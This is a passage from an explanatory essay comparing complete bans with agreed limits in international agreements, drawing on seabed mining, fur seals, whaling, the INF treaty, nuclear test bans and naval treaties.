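One determined member of the Council can delay mining regulations, but a permanent ban would require the parties to change the convention's seabed rules. The Council would first have to agree to that change by consensus. China, Japan, Russia and Nauru all want regulations that allow mining, so any of them with a seat could block it. The Assembly could adopt a general policy against mining with fewer votes, but a later Assembly could reverse it.

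Blocking the regulations also leaves the rest of the system in place. The Antarctic minerals convention never took effect because Australia and France refused to ratify it, which left no legal route to a mine. The seabed convention is in force, the contracts still run, and a company can apply to mine even without regulations. If one company applied and the experts recommended approval, the campaign would need 24 votes to stop the application, whereas it needs only one to block the regulations.

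The campaign has lasted this long partly because no company has applied to the International Seabed Authority to start mining. The Metals Company, the most likely to do so, applied to the United States instead, where the 46 countries that support a moratorium have no vote. Antarctic campaigners never had to deal with a company seeking permission elsewhere, because no company wanted to mine in Antarctica in 1991.

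Some members of the campaign also have reasons not to want a permanent ban. Germany supports a pause, but a German federal institute holds one of the exploration contracts that the Council extended in July 2026, so Germany keeps its priority for mining if the pause ends.

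## Fur seals shared in 1911, whaling stopped in 1982

The Antarctic and seabed negotiators argued over minerals that nobody was extracting. Fur seals and whales already supported industries and were becoming scarce when governments tried to limit the hunt. Four governments saved the fur seals by banning one way of hunting them and dividing the proceeds of the other. Governments and companies tried for fifty years to limit whale catches before a majority of states voted to set the commercial catch at zero.

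### Why hunting seals at sea was wasteful

Northern fur seals spend most of the year in the ocean and come ashore in summer to breed on a few islands. The largest herd used the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired when it bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. Smaller herds used Russia's Commander Islands and Japan's Robben Island. Young males gather apart from the breeding animals, and one bull mates with dozens of females, so hunters on land could kill many young males without reducing the number of pups born the next year. The U.S. government earned substantial royalties from the skins. According to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, the government sent the naturalist Henry Wood Elliott to the islands in 1872 to find the most profitable way to manage a sustainable harvest.

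Hunters on ships could not choose their animals in this way. They killed whatever seals surfaced nearby, including many females that were feeding a pup on shore and already carrying the next one, so taking one skin could kill three seals. Many of the seals they shot sank before a boat could reach them. But Canadian and Japanese captains had no access to the islands, and another ship might take any seal they spared.

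The United States first tried to stop the Canadians by claiming authority over the Bering Sea. In 1893 an arbitration tribunal rejected that claim and wrote its own rules to protect the herd. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* concludes that the rules lacked a sound scientific basis and that sealing at sea increased under them. The rules also did not bind Japan, whose ships could hunt closer to the islands than the Canadians could. In 1897 the United States banned its own citizens from hunting seals at sea, which left more seals for hunters from other countries.

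### The bargain of 1911

The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, signed the *Convention for the Preservation and Protection of Fur Seals* in Washington on 7 July 1911. It banned sealing at sea in the North Pacific north of the 30th parallel. Indigenous hunters could still hunt seals from canoes with crews of up to five, if they used no firearms and did not work for anyone else.

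Any party could seize a ship that broke the ban, except in another party's territorial waters, but only the ship's own government could try the crew. The parties also closed their ports to sealing ships and agreed to import skins from the three herds only if they were certified as coming from an authorized harvest on land. Captains therefore had little reason to switch to the flag of a fifth country, because they could not have legally sold their catch in any of the four. Britain's participation was especially important because the treaty valued the skins at London market prices.

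In return, the states that owned the islands shared their harvests. The United States and Russia each agreed to deliver 15 percent of their skins to Canada and 15 percent to Japan, measured by both number and value. Japan owed 10 percent each to the United States, Canada and Russia. Britain would have owed 10 percent each to the other three if a herd had settled on its territory.

Suppose that in one year the United States took 20,000 skins, Russia 4,000 and Japan 1,000. These harvests are invented, but the shares are those in the treaty.

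| Harvest | Skins taken | To the United States | To Russia | To Japan | To Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pribilof Islands | 20,000 | 14,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Commander Islands | 4,000 | 0 | 2,800 | 600 | 600 |
| Robben Island | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 700 | 100 |
| Total | 25,000 | 14,100 | 2,900 | 4,300 | 3,700 |

Canada would get 3,700 skins without sending out a ship. If a skin sold for $40 and cost $30 to obtain at sea, a Canadian fleet that caught 4,000 seals would make a profit of $40,000, while the treaty share would be worth $148,000. The American government would give up 6,000 skins but would no longer lose breeding females to the schooners.

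The herd was small in 1911, so the sealing states would have had to wait for most of these gains. The United States therefore advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, which it could recover by keeping some of their skins. At $40 a skin, each advance was worth 5,000 skins, or one country's Pribilof share for a year and eight months in the example. The treaty also guaranteed each country at least 1,000 American skins a year, even if its 15 percent share came to less. If the United States stopped the harvest, it owed each country $10,000 a year, which it could also recover later. But if the herd fell below 100,000, the United States could suspend the harvest and pay nothing.

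A committee of the U.S. Congress, reporting on the bill to carry out the treaty, called sealing at sea the "scourge of the fur-seal herd" and expected the seals to increase rapidly once it ended. The Pribilof herd grew from roughly 200,000 in 1912 to well over a million in the 1940s. Congress also stopped the commercial harvest on the islands for five years from 1912, so the ban at sea was not the only cause of the early growth. But the herd kept growing after the harvest resumed.

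In *The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (2003) treats the treaty as a model of successful cooperation. He explains that it created a gain, divided it in fixed shares that left each country better off inside than outside, and deterred newcomers. The trade rule made leaving costly. Conditions were also favorable, because only four governments had to agree and the seals returned each year to beaches that three of them owned.

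Japan later gave notice that it would leave, complaining that the seals damaged its fisheries, and the treaty ended in October 1941. In 1957 the four countries signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which renewed the ban on commercial sealing at sea and again gave Canada and Japan 15 percent each of the American and Soviet harvests.

### One Antarctic quota and the race to fill it

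Whales do not come ashore, so no government could control the hunt from its own beaches or offer the others a share of its harvest. From the mid-1920s, factory ships with stern ramps could process whales on the high seas, where British licensing on the islands near Antarctica did not apply.

The first workable limits on whaling came from companies rather than governments. Sidney Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* describes how 41 factory ships killed more than 40,000 whales in the 1930–31 season and produced so much oil that the price collapsed. The Norwegian and British companies then agreed on a quota for each expedition, which its owner could sell. Norwegian companies wanted quotas based on the size of a ship's oil tanks, while British ones wanted them based on its capacity to process whales, but they reached agreement because both wanted a higher oil price.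 The arrangement kept production down until Germany and Japan expanded their Antarctic fleets in the late 1930s. The companies had no equivalent of the fur seal treaty's trade rule to discourage these newcomers.

The companies also needed a common measure for different species. They counted one blue whale as about 110 barrels of oil and converted the other species into blue whales, and this measure became the blue whale unit. After the war, one unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

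Fifteen states signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. It created the International Whaling Commission, which sets binding rules in a document called the Schedule. The Commission put a single limit on the whole Antarctic catch of baleen whales, 16,000 units at first and still 15,000 in 1959. The convention barred the Commission from allocating quotas to particular ships or groups of ships. Each fleet therefore tried to kill as many whales as it could before the total catch reached the limit and the season closed. Companies bought faster catcher boats, and the season shrank from roughly four months just after the war to about two in the mid-1950s.

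Counting whales in units also did not protect the rarest species. A limit of 15,000 units allowed 15,000 blue whales, 30,000 fin whales or an equivalent mixture. As blue whales became scarce, the fleets caught mainly fin whales, but a gunner who met a blue whale still had a strong incentive to shoot it.

Governments that wanted to end the race had to negotiate national shares outside the Commission. *International Whaling Commission*, a summary from the time, records that those talks failed in 1959 and that Norway and then the Netherlands left the convention. Both had rejoined by 1962, when the five Antarctic whaling states agreed on shares: 33 percent for Japan, 32 for Norway, 20 for the Soviet Union, 9 for Britain and 6 for the Netherlands. A country that bought another's fleet also got the fleet's quota, which was the main reason Japan bought foreign fleets.

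The agreement ended the scramble for shares but left the total quota far too high. In the 1962–63 season the fleets could not find enough whales to fill the 15,000-unit quota that governments had spent years dividing, and caught about 11,300 units. The Commission cut the limit sharply over the following years and replaced the blue whale unit with separate limits for each species in 1972.

### The whales that the Soviet fleets did not report

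National shares work only if each country reports its catch honestly, and the Soviet Union did not. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed the Soviet catches from industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists. They estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them to the Commission, about one in three. In the Antarctic, the whalers killed about 48,700 humpbacks and reported 2,710.

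The national shares failed this test before they were final. In 1961–62 the Soviet Union had set itself a voluntary limit of 20 percent of the total catch. It reported taking 18.5 percent but took 28 percent. State planners set high production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and the fleets met them.

The false reports also misled the scientists who advised on limits. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The Commission believed that too many males were being taken, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 meters to get hunters to take more females, which were the depleted sex.

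Each government inspected its own ships, and the Soviet Union resisted international observers for years. The Commission's observer scheme did not start until 1972. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011) found in *Soviet illegal whaling* that the scheme ended the largest frauds, but that Japanese and Soviet observers watched each other's fleets and some illegal catches continued.

### A rule that needed better numbers

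In 1974 the Commission adopted the New Management Procedure, which was meant to set catch limits by biology rather than bargaining. It is based on maximum sustainable yield. A whale population at its natural limit hardly grows, and a very small one produces few calves. At some size in between, the population produces its largest surplus, which hunters can take every year without reducing the population.

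The procedure sorted whale stocks by comparing their size with the level that gives this maximum yield. Whalers could take up to 90 percent of the yield from stocks at or above that level, and the limit dropped by 10 percent for each 1 percent that a stock fell short. The Schedule, in the copy kept by the Marine Mammal Commission, allowed no commercial whaling on "Protection Stocks", those more than 10 percent short of that level.

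Suppose a stock gives its maximum yield of 1,200 whales a year when it numbers 60,000. The catch limit is 1,080 at 60,000 whales, 540 at 57,000, and zero below 54,000. A scientist who estimates the stock at 60,000, give or take 20 percent, cannot tell the Commission whether the limit should be 1,080 or zero.

Few estimates were even that good. The scientists had to know how many whales there were, how many there had been before whaling, and how fast the population could grow. Much of their evidence came from the whalers' own catch records and from how many whales a boat caught in a day. The daily catch can stay high while a population shrinks, because whalers move to wherever the remaining animals gather. The Scientific Committee often disagreed, and a government could pick the estimate that suited it. In 1992 the Commission recognized that these rules "had proved to be deficient in several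 respects", according to its *Annual Report 1998*.

### The vote of 1982

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The Commission, which then had 14 members, refused, arguing that it was more practical to regulate each species and stock separately. The idea came back as more countries joined the Commission. In 1979 Australia, which had closed its last whaling station the year before, asked the Commission to consider a worldwide ban, according to a report by Fisheries and Oceans Canada.

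In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, for a halt. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union, which all had whaling industries, voted against it. A change to the Schedule needs three quarters of the votes cast for or against, so 24 of the 32 would have been enough.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero from the 1985–86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. Under the same paragraph, 10(e), the Commission would assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and consider other limits. Indigenous communities could continue to hunt under separate limits, much as they had under the fur seal treaty.

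This was nominally a moratorium, meant to last until scientists knew more, but the zero limit had no end date and the Commission promised only to consider new limits. Earlier Antarctic limits had applied to one season at a time, so when the Commission could not agree on one in 1964, the whaling states set their own. After 1986, the limit stayed at zero if members disagreed. Opponents of whaling could now keep the halt with just over a quarter of the votes, the same share that whaling states had previously needed to block a cut.

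### Why the review did not end the halt

The Scientific Committee did what paragraph 10(e) asked, but not until after 1990. It developed the Revised Management Procedure, which needs only the record of past catches and survey estimates of current numbers, with their margins of error. The more uncertain the estimates, the smaller the catch the procedure allows. It allows none if a stock appears to be below 54 percent of its size before whaling. The scientists tested the procedure on populations simulated over a hundred years, including cases in which the catch records or surveys were badly wrong.

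The Commission accepted the core of the procedure in 1992 but did not adopt it the following year. Philip Hammond, who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest. In 1994 the Commission endorsed the finished version but said in *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) that it still needed, among other things, an effective system of inspection and observation. It would set no catch limits until it had agreed on this larger package, the Revised Management Scheme. In the same resolution, the Commission asked for an investigation of past catch data because the Soviet frauds were just becoming public.

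Some opponents of whaling saw that this condition could help them. According to Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994), Greenpeace and the International Fund for Animal Welfare argued that disagreement over monitoring could still delay commercial whaling indefinitely. They had a reason to stress this point, because they were defending their acceptance of the scientific procedure against more radical groups, but they turned out to be right.

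Talks on the scheme lasted until 2006. In 2000 a Japanese delegate accused the United States, Britain and New Zealand of deliberately delaying them, according to The Japan Times' *IWC stands by whaling ban* (2000). *The 'moratorium'*, a page from the Commission's old website, reports that members still disagreed at a meeting in Monaco the next year about how many ships should carry international observers. Governments also argued over who would pay for supervision, how to trace whale meat from ship to shop, and whether adopting the scheme would automatically end the moratorium.

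By 2005 little basis for agreement remained. Denmark and South Korea's proposal for continuing the talks got 2 votes in favor and 26 against, with 27 abstentions. A rival proposal from Ireland and others got 25 in favor and 3 against, with 28 abstentions. According to the International Whaling Commission's press release from its *57th Annual General Meeting*, many countries thought that neither proposal went far enough. In 2006 the Commission agreed that the talks had reached an impasse and planned no further work on the scheme. At the same meeting, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the halt "no longer necessary", but lifting the halt would have taken 49 of the 65 votes.

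The last serious attempt at sharing came in 2010, when the Commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year deal that would have replaced whaling under exemptions with agreed catches under the Commission's control. In their draft, which the International Whaling Commission (2010) circulated before its meeting in Morocco, they described two subjects as particularly difficult: the table of catch limits, including whether Southern Hemisphere catches should decline over time, and international trade in whale products. The members did not adopt the proposal.

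### How Norway, Iceland and Japan kept hunting

A member that objects to a change in the Schedule within 90 days is not bound by it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Without this right, some whaling states would probably not have joined. Norway objected to the 1982 decision and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It caught 157 minke whales that year and more than 700 in 2014. The Commission has repeatedly asked Norway to stop but cannot require it to.

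Iceland did not object in time because its parliament decided against it by a single vote. It left the Commission in 1992 and later applied to rejoin with a reservation that would exempt it from the halt. In 2001 the members disagreed about whether to accept the reservation and whether they had the power to decide. Iceland rejoined with the reservation in 2002.

Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under an article of the convention that lets a government issue permits to kill whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program did not qualify. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It no longer hunts in the Antarctic, so its departure ended the hunt that its opponents disliked most.

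The three countries killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). The halt has reduced commercial whaling to a small fraction of its former size but has not ended it. It also left the remaining hunts outside the supervision that the Commission spent twelve years trying to design.

The Commission, which now has 89 members, met in Hobart, Australia, in the autumn of 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led to renewed commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day (Mongabay, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). If all 89 members voted, 23 could keep the halt in place. The same voting rule also hinders opponents of whaling when they propose new measures,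 and their proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed again.

Iceland may soon stop whaling. In September its government said it would submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently. *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026) reported that Icelandic whalers had killed 80 fin whales that season out of a quota of 150. Kristján Loftsson, who runs the last active whaling company, told Reuters that earlier bills had all "ended in nothing".

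### Inspection, new members and moral views

The Soviet catches are the best evidence in any of these cases that sharing is hard to check. An inspector has to be on every ship, all season, to know whether a fleet took 20 percent of the catch or 28. Under a complete ban, seeing a factory ship with a whale on its ramp is enough to show a violation. But most governments did not know the scale of the fraud in 1982, although some at the Commission suspected cheating. The fraud mattered more to the talks of the 1990s, when it gave governments a good reason to insist on strict supervision.

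Observers, satellite tracking and genetic tests of meat could have covered most whaling, which had shrunk to a few fleets, but a reliable inspection scheme probably would not have changed many votes. The British government wrote in its policy paper *The International Whaling Commission* that it opposed all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples. A government with that view has no reason to accept an inspection scheme that would allow whaling to resume. The failure of the 2010 proposal also suggests that inspection was not the main obstacle, because the hardest disputes were over how many whales to kill and where the meat could go.

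New members explain how the halt passed. Seven opponents would have been half of the 14 members in 1972, but they were fewer than a quarter of those who voted for or against in 1982. Most of the newcomers had no whaling industry, so they lost nothing by voting for the halt. Recruitment has since added votes for whaling as well. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* links the Caribbean state's position to Japanese aid, which the state's commissioner put at more than $200 million over two decades. OceanCare campaigns against whaling, but the aid figure comes from the pro-whaling side. Such recruits helped produce the pro-whaling majority of one in 2006, which was far too small to lift the halt.

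Changed moral views are probably the best explanation for why so many governments still oppose commercial whaling, even though the Commission's own scientists could now calculate safe catches. Neither inspection nor membership explains this opposition. Holt described a slow but steady growth in the belief that commercial whaling is inherently inhumane and should stop because it no longer meets any human need. Better inspection and larger whale populations do not answer that objection. It is also an easy view to hold in countries without whalers, while Norway and Japan, which still have them, continue to hunt.

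## Nuclear missiles, nuclear tests and warships: zero against agreed limits

The dispute over whaling was more about the number of whales and the morality of killing them than about inspection. Inspection matters more in arms control, because a state that keeps an agreement while its rival cheats may later lose a war. Arms negotiators have tried ceilings, ratios, pauses and complete bans, sometimes on the same weapon, so their experience is the best evidence on whether a complete ban is easier to check than a limit.

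### One hundred warheads or none

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a three-warhead missile on a mobile launcher that could hit any city in Western Europe. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap missiles it had deployed, while the United States would only have had to cancel planned ones, and the Soviet Union refused. "We didn't want the zero," the Soviet spokesman Gennady Gerasimov recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987).

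The negotiators then spent years on numbers in between. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed that neither side would have such missiles in Europe, and that each could have 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on US territory. The Soviet limit amounted to 33 SS-20s. This was an allocation, like a national whaling quota, and both governments wrote it into their draft treaties in the spring of 1987.

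American officials still preferred zero. In April 1987 they told the Soviet side that giving up the last 100 warheads would simplify the difficult questions of verification, according to a secret US history of the talks that the CIA (2013) later declassified.

A ban can be easier to verify than a limit. Suppose satellites and inspectors together have a one-in-five chance of spotting any given missile in a year. A state that may keep 33 missiles and secretly has 40 runs little risk of being caught, because the other side will see about eight and would have to find 34 to prove a violation. If the state may have none and hides seven, the other side has a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.8^7) of seeing at least one, which would be enough to prove a violation.

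| Question | 100 warheads each | None |
|---|---|---|
| May factories make the missiles and crews test them? | Yes, to keep the remaining force working | No |
| What does it mean if inspectors find one? | Nothing, unless the total is too high | A violation, once the deadline for destruction has passed |
| Where do inspectors need to go? | Any site that could hold a missile or launcher | Declared and former missile sites, and one factory in each country |
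| May a state convert the missiles to other uses? | The United States wanted this right | No |
| Where may the missiles stand? | Disputed | Nowhere |

The two sides disagreed over where to put the missiles. NZPA-Reuter's *Gorbachev moves to revitalise stalling talks* reported at the time that the Soviet Union wanted its 100 warheads in Asia to counter American nuclear forces there. The United States replied that it could then station its own 100 in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory. A ban removed the need to agree on locations or count missiles.

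On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles*, he also agreed to eliminate the shorter-range missiles, which had ranges of roughly 300 to 600 miles. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the White House welcomed the news and noted that a complete ban "would facilitate verification as well". George Shultz, the secretary of state, also thought a total ban would be easier to police than an agreed limit on the number of weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification*.

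Gorbachev presented the offer as a concession to Asian countries, and he later said that the Pershing IIs in Europe, a few minutes' flight from Moscow, had been "like holding a gun to our head", according to the Gorbachev Foundation (2012). Easier checking was probably not his motive. Some NATO governments worried that zero would leave them exposed to larger Soviet conventional forces, and *Milestones*, a US State Department history, concludes that European public opinion persuaded them to accept it.

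The verification argument was also useful to states that had other reasons to want zero. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, recalled in a memoir from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China both pressed Moscow to give up the missiles in Asia. They pointed out that the US Senate would find a treaty with zero missiles easier to approve because zero was easier to verify, and neither said that it disliked being a target.

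### What inspectors still had to do

Once the Soviet Union had accepted zero, the United States dropped its demand to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. Officials explained that there would be no factories or launch sites left to inspect, Time reported. The magazine also reported that the FBI, the CIA and some allies had fought the demand because they feared that Moscow would accept it and send its own inspectors to American plants. Going to zero gave the administration a reason it could defend in public for abandoning a proposal it no longer wanted. The reason was also sound, because suspect-site inspection had mattered most when each side could keep a legal force in which to hide extra missiles.

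A total ban did not remove the verification problem entirely. In October 1987 the Soviet side disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. An inspector could not easily tell by looking whether a factory was building the legal missile or the banned one. The Soviet negotiators therefore proposed that Americans keep permanent watch at the gates of the SS-25 plant at Votkinsk. Soviet inspectors got the same right at a plant in Utah that had made parts of the Pershing II.

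Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including those with conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Crews burned, blew up or crushed the rocket stages and cut up the cruise missiles. Each country first removed its nuclear devices and kept them, partly because the Americans saw serious difficulties in verifying the destruction of warheads.

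A ban was simpler to verify than a limit of 100 warheads, but it still required inspections and a long treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that no US treaty before the INF treaty had put American inspectors on Soviet soil. The INF treaty, which abolished the weapons it covered, ran to about 200 pages. The two arms agreements of 1972 had covered missile defenses in six typewritten pages and offensive weapons in a page and a half.

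### How the missile ban ended

The right to inspect ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were gone. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometers. Russia denied it and later said the missile, the 9M729, had a maximum range of 480 kilometers.

American intelligence officials explained in 2018 how they thought Russia had developed the banned 9M729 missile. The treaty let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia, they said, had tested the 9M729 over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a short distance from a mobile one, and had then combined the two. The treaty banned all missiles it covered with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, but checking compliance near the lower limit still required measuring a missile's range,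 which a total ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Besides the cheating, American officials saw a growing disadvantage in keeping a ban that bound only two countries, because China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the banned missiles. The documents that the National Security Archive (2019) published that day include Soviet offers of even more intrusive inspections than the treaty required. Such inspections might have settled the argument about the 9M729, but by then neither country had the right to carry them out. Russia said it would not deploy missiles of the banned kind unless the United States did, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

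### Nuclear tests, from a pause to a yearly quota of inspections

The first halt to nuclear testing had no written agreement and no inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, when they opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Each government announced its own halt. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with only a day or two's warning, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, so it must have been preparing for some time.

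Because preparations for a test look much like other work in a desert, the Soviet Union had been able to get ready during the pause while the United States did not. This bothered American officials for decades. But better monitoring of explosions would not have helped, since the tests themselves were not secret. The pause ended because the Soviet leadership decided during the Berlin crisis to resume testing.

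The negotiators in Geneva could agree on a permanent ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Instruments could identify a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in space or under water, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. So the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. It first asked for about twenty visits a year and had lowered its request to seven by early 1963. The Soviet Union regarded compulsory inspection as espionage and offered two or three.

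Suppose that instruments left 70 tremors a year unexplained and that ten of them were tests. Seven inspections of tremors picked at random would have a 68 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have a 37 percent chance. Either chance might deter a state that expected to test every year, but neither number of inspections would be likely to catch a state that tested only once. Both sides had accepted inspection in principle, but neither would close the gap between three and seven. They bargained over a quota of inspections much as whaling states had bargained over a quota of whales.

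The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shook both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* treats it as the first impetus for real nuclear arms control. In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took about ten days to finish a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The ban applied wherever each government could detect the others' tests from its own territory. Testing continued underground, where most of the roughly two thousand nuclear tests in history have taken place.

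### The trouble with 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not limit the number of tests. A seismograph can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometers away, but measuring whether it was 140 kilotons or 180 is much harder.

Seismologists estimate a test's yield from the magnitude of the shock, and the relation depends on the rock. The hard, old rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried the waves well, while the hotter rock under Nevada absorbed more of them, so the same bomb registered about 0.35 to 0.4 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so applying the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have given an estimate of more than 400 kilotons.

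The treaty stayed in the Senate for years. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes it as "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating". In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site, using seismographs and a cable buried beside the bomb. That gave both sides a known yield to calibrate their instruments against, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. A complete ban would not have needed this measurement, because a magnitude that large would have been enough to prove a violation.

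### Why the 1996 treaty chose zero

This advantage disappears for very small explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, forbids any nuclear explosion, however small. Its network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. The network has detected every North Korean test, including the first, in 2006, which was probably smaller than that. But a seismograph on another continent cannot distinguish an explosion equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT from no explosion at all.

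The nuclear powers had at first wanted to continue very small tests but disagreed about how small. The United States favored a limit of a few pounds of TNT, Britain a somewhat higher one, Russia about ten tons and France a few hundred. Each country's figure suited the experiments its laboratories wanted to do. In August 1995 France and then the United States backed a limit of zero. By then a panel of scientists had advised the American government that such small tests would add little to its confidence in its weapons.

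This is the clearest case so far of the convergence Schelling described. Each of the other available limits favored one party, so the parties settled on zero, the only figure that favored none. There was also outside pressure. According to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026), the talks made serious progress only after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995. Countries without nuclear weapons had expected a full test ban as part of the bargain. France and China nearly derailed the talks by insisting on a last series of tests before they would stop.

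India refused to accept the text, and the negotiating conference worked by consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The treaty still could not enter into force until 44 named countries that had nuclear reactors ratified it. According to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 179 countries have ratified it. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection under it.

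### The test ban in 2025 and 2026

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea, the only country to test in this century, last did so in 2017. The halt has lasted much longer than the 1958 halt, although it too depends on each government's decision.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced an order to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the order went to the wrong department, because the Department of Energy tests the weapons and already does so in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. The energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve a nuclear explosion.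 President Putin told Russian officials to prepare proposals for their own tests.

Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In February 2026 an American official said that China had carried out one such test in June 2020 and had prepared others with yields of hundreds of tons. Tests of that size are at or below the limit of what the monitoring network can reliably identify, especially if a country muffles the shock by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Outsiders therefore can't settle whether such tests took place, but the phrase "equal basis" makes American policy depend on it.

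The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the General Assembly on 31 August that even contemplating a return to testing was dangerous (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). No government had openly resumed explosive tests by mid-November. Robert Floyd, head of the organization that runs the monitoring network, warned then that a new test could set off a "domino effect" (Sputnik, *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”*, 2026).

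### Ratios for battleships and ceilings for warheads

Limits above zero have also worked, sometimes for many years. In February 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to stop building battleships for ten years and to hold their battleship fleets to fixed totals. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed that everyone stop where they were, which made existing strength the obvious yardstick for setting the shares.

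Japan argued for seven tons of warships to every ten American tons and settled for six. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew they could accept six.

The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it needed none, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers would report it. The British Admiralty thought "there can be no real doubt" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. Spies could miss a few hundred extra tons on a ship, but nobody thought such small cheating mattered.

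The ratio broke down because Japan objected to its smaller share. Many Japanese naval officers resented it, and in the 1930s their government demanded the same maximum for all the powers. The United States and Britain refused, since they had more than one ocean to defend and equal fleets would have left Japan stronger in the Pacific. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Equal shares are as obvious a standard as any other, and an unequal share may look fair when a treaty is signed but insulting twelve years later. A ban would have given Japan no ratio to resent, though a government set on conquest in Asia would hardly have kept to a ban on battleships either.

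New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, avoided that grievance by setting equal ceilings. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit the other side's bases up to eighteen times a year, and could choose a missile and count the warheads on it under a cover that hid their design. Both countries met the ceilings by the 2018 deadline. Rivals can therefore verify a numerical limit, even on nuclear warheads, if they accept enough inspections.

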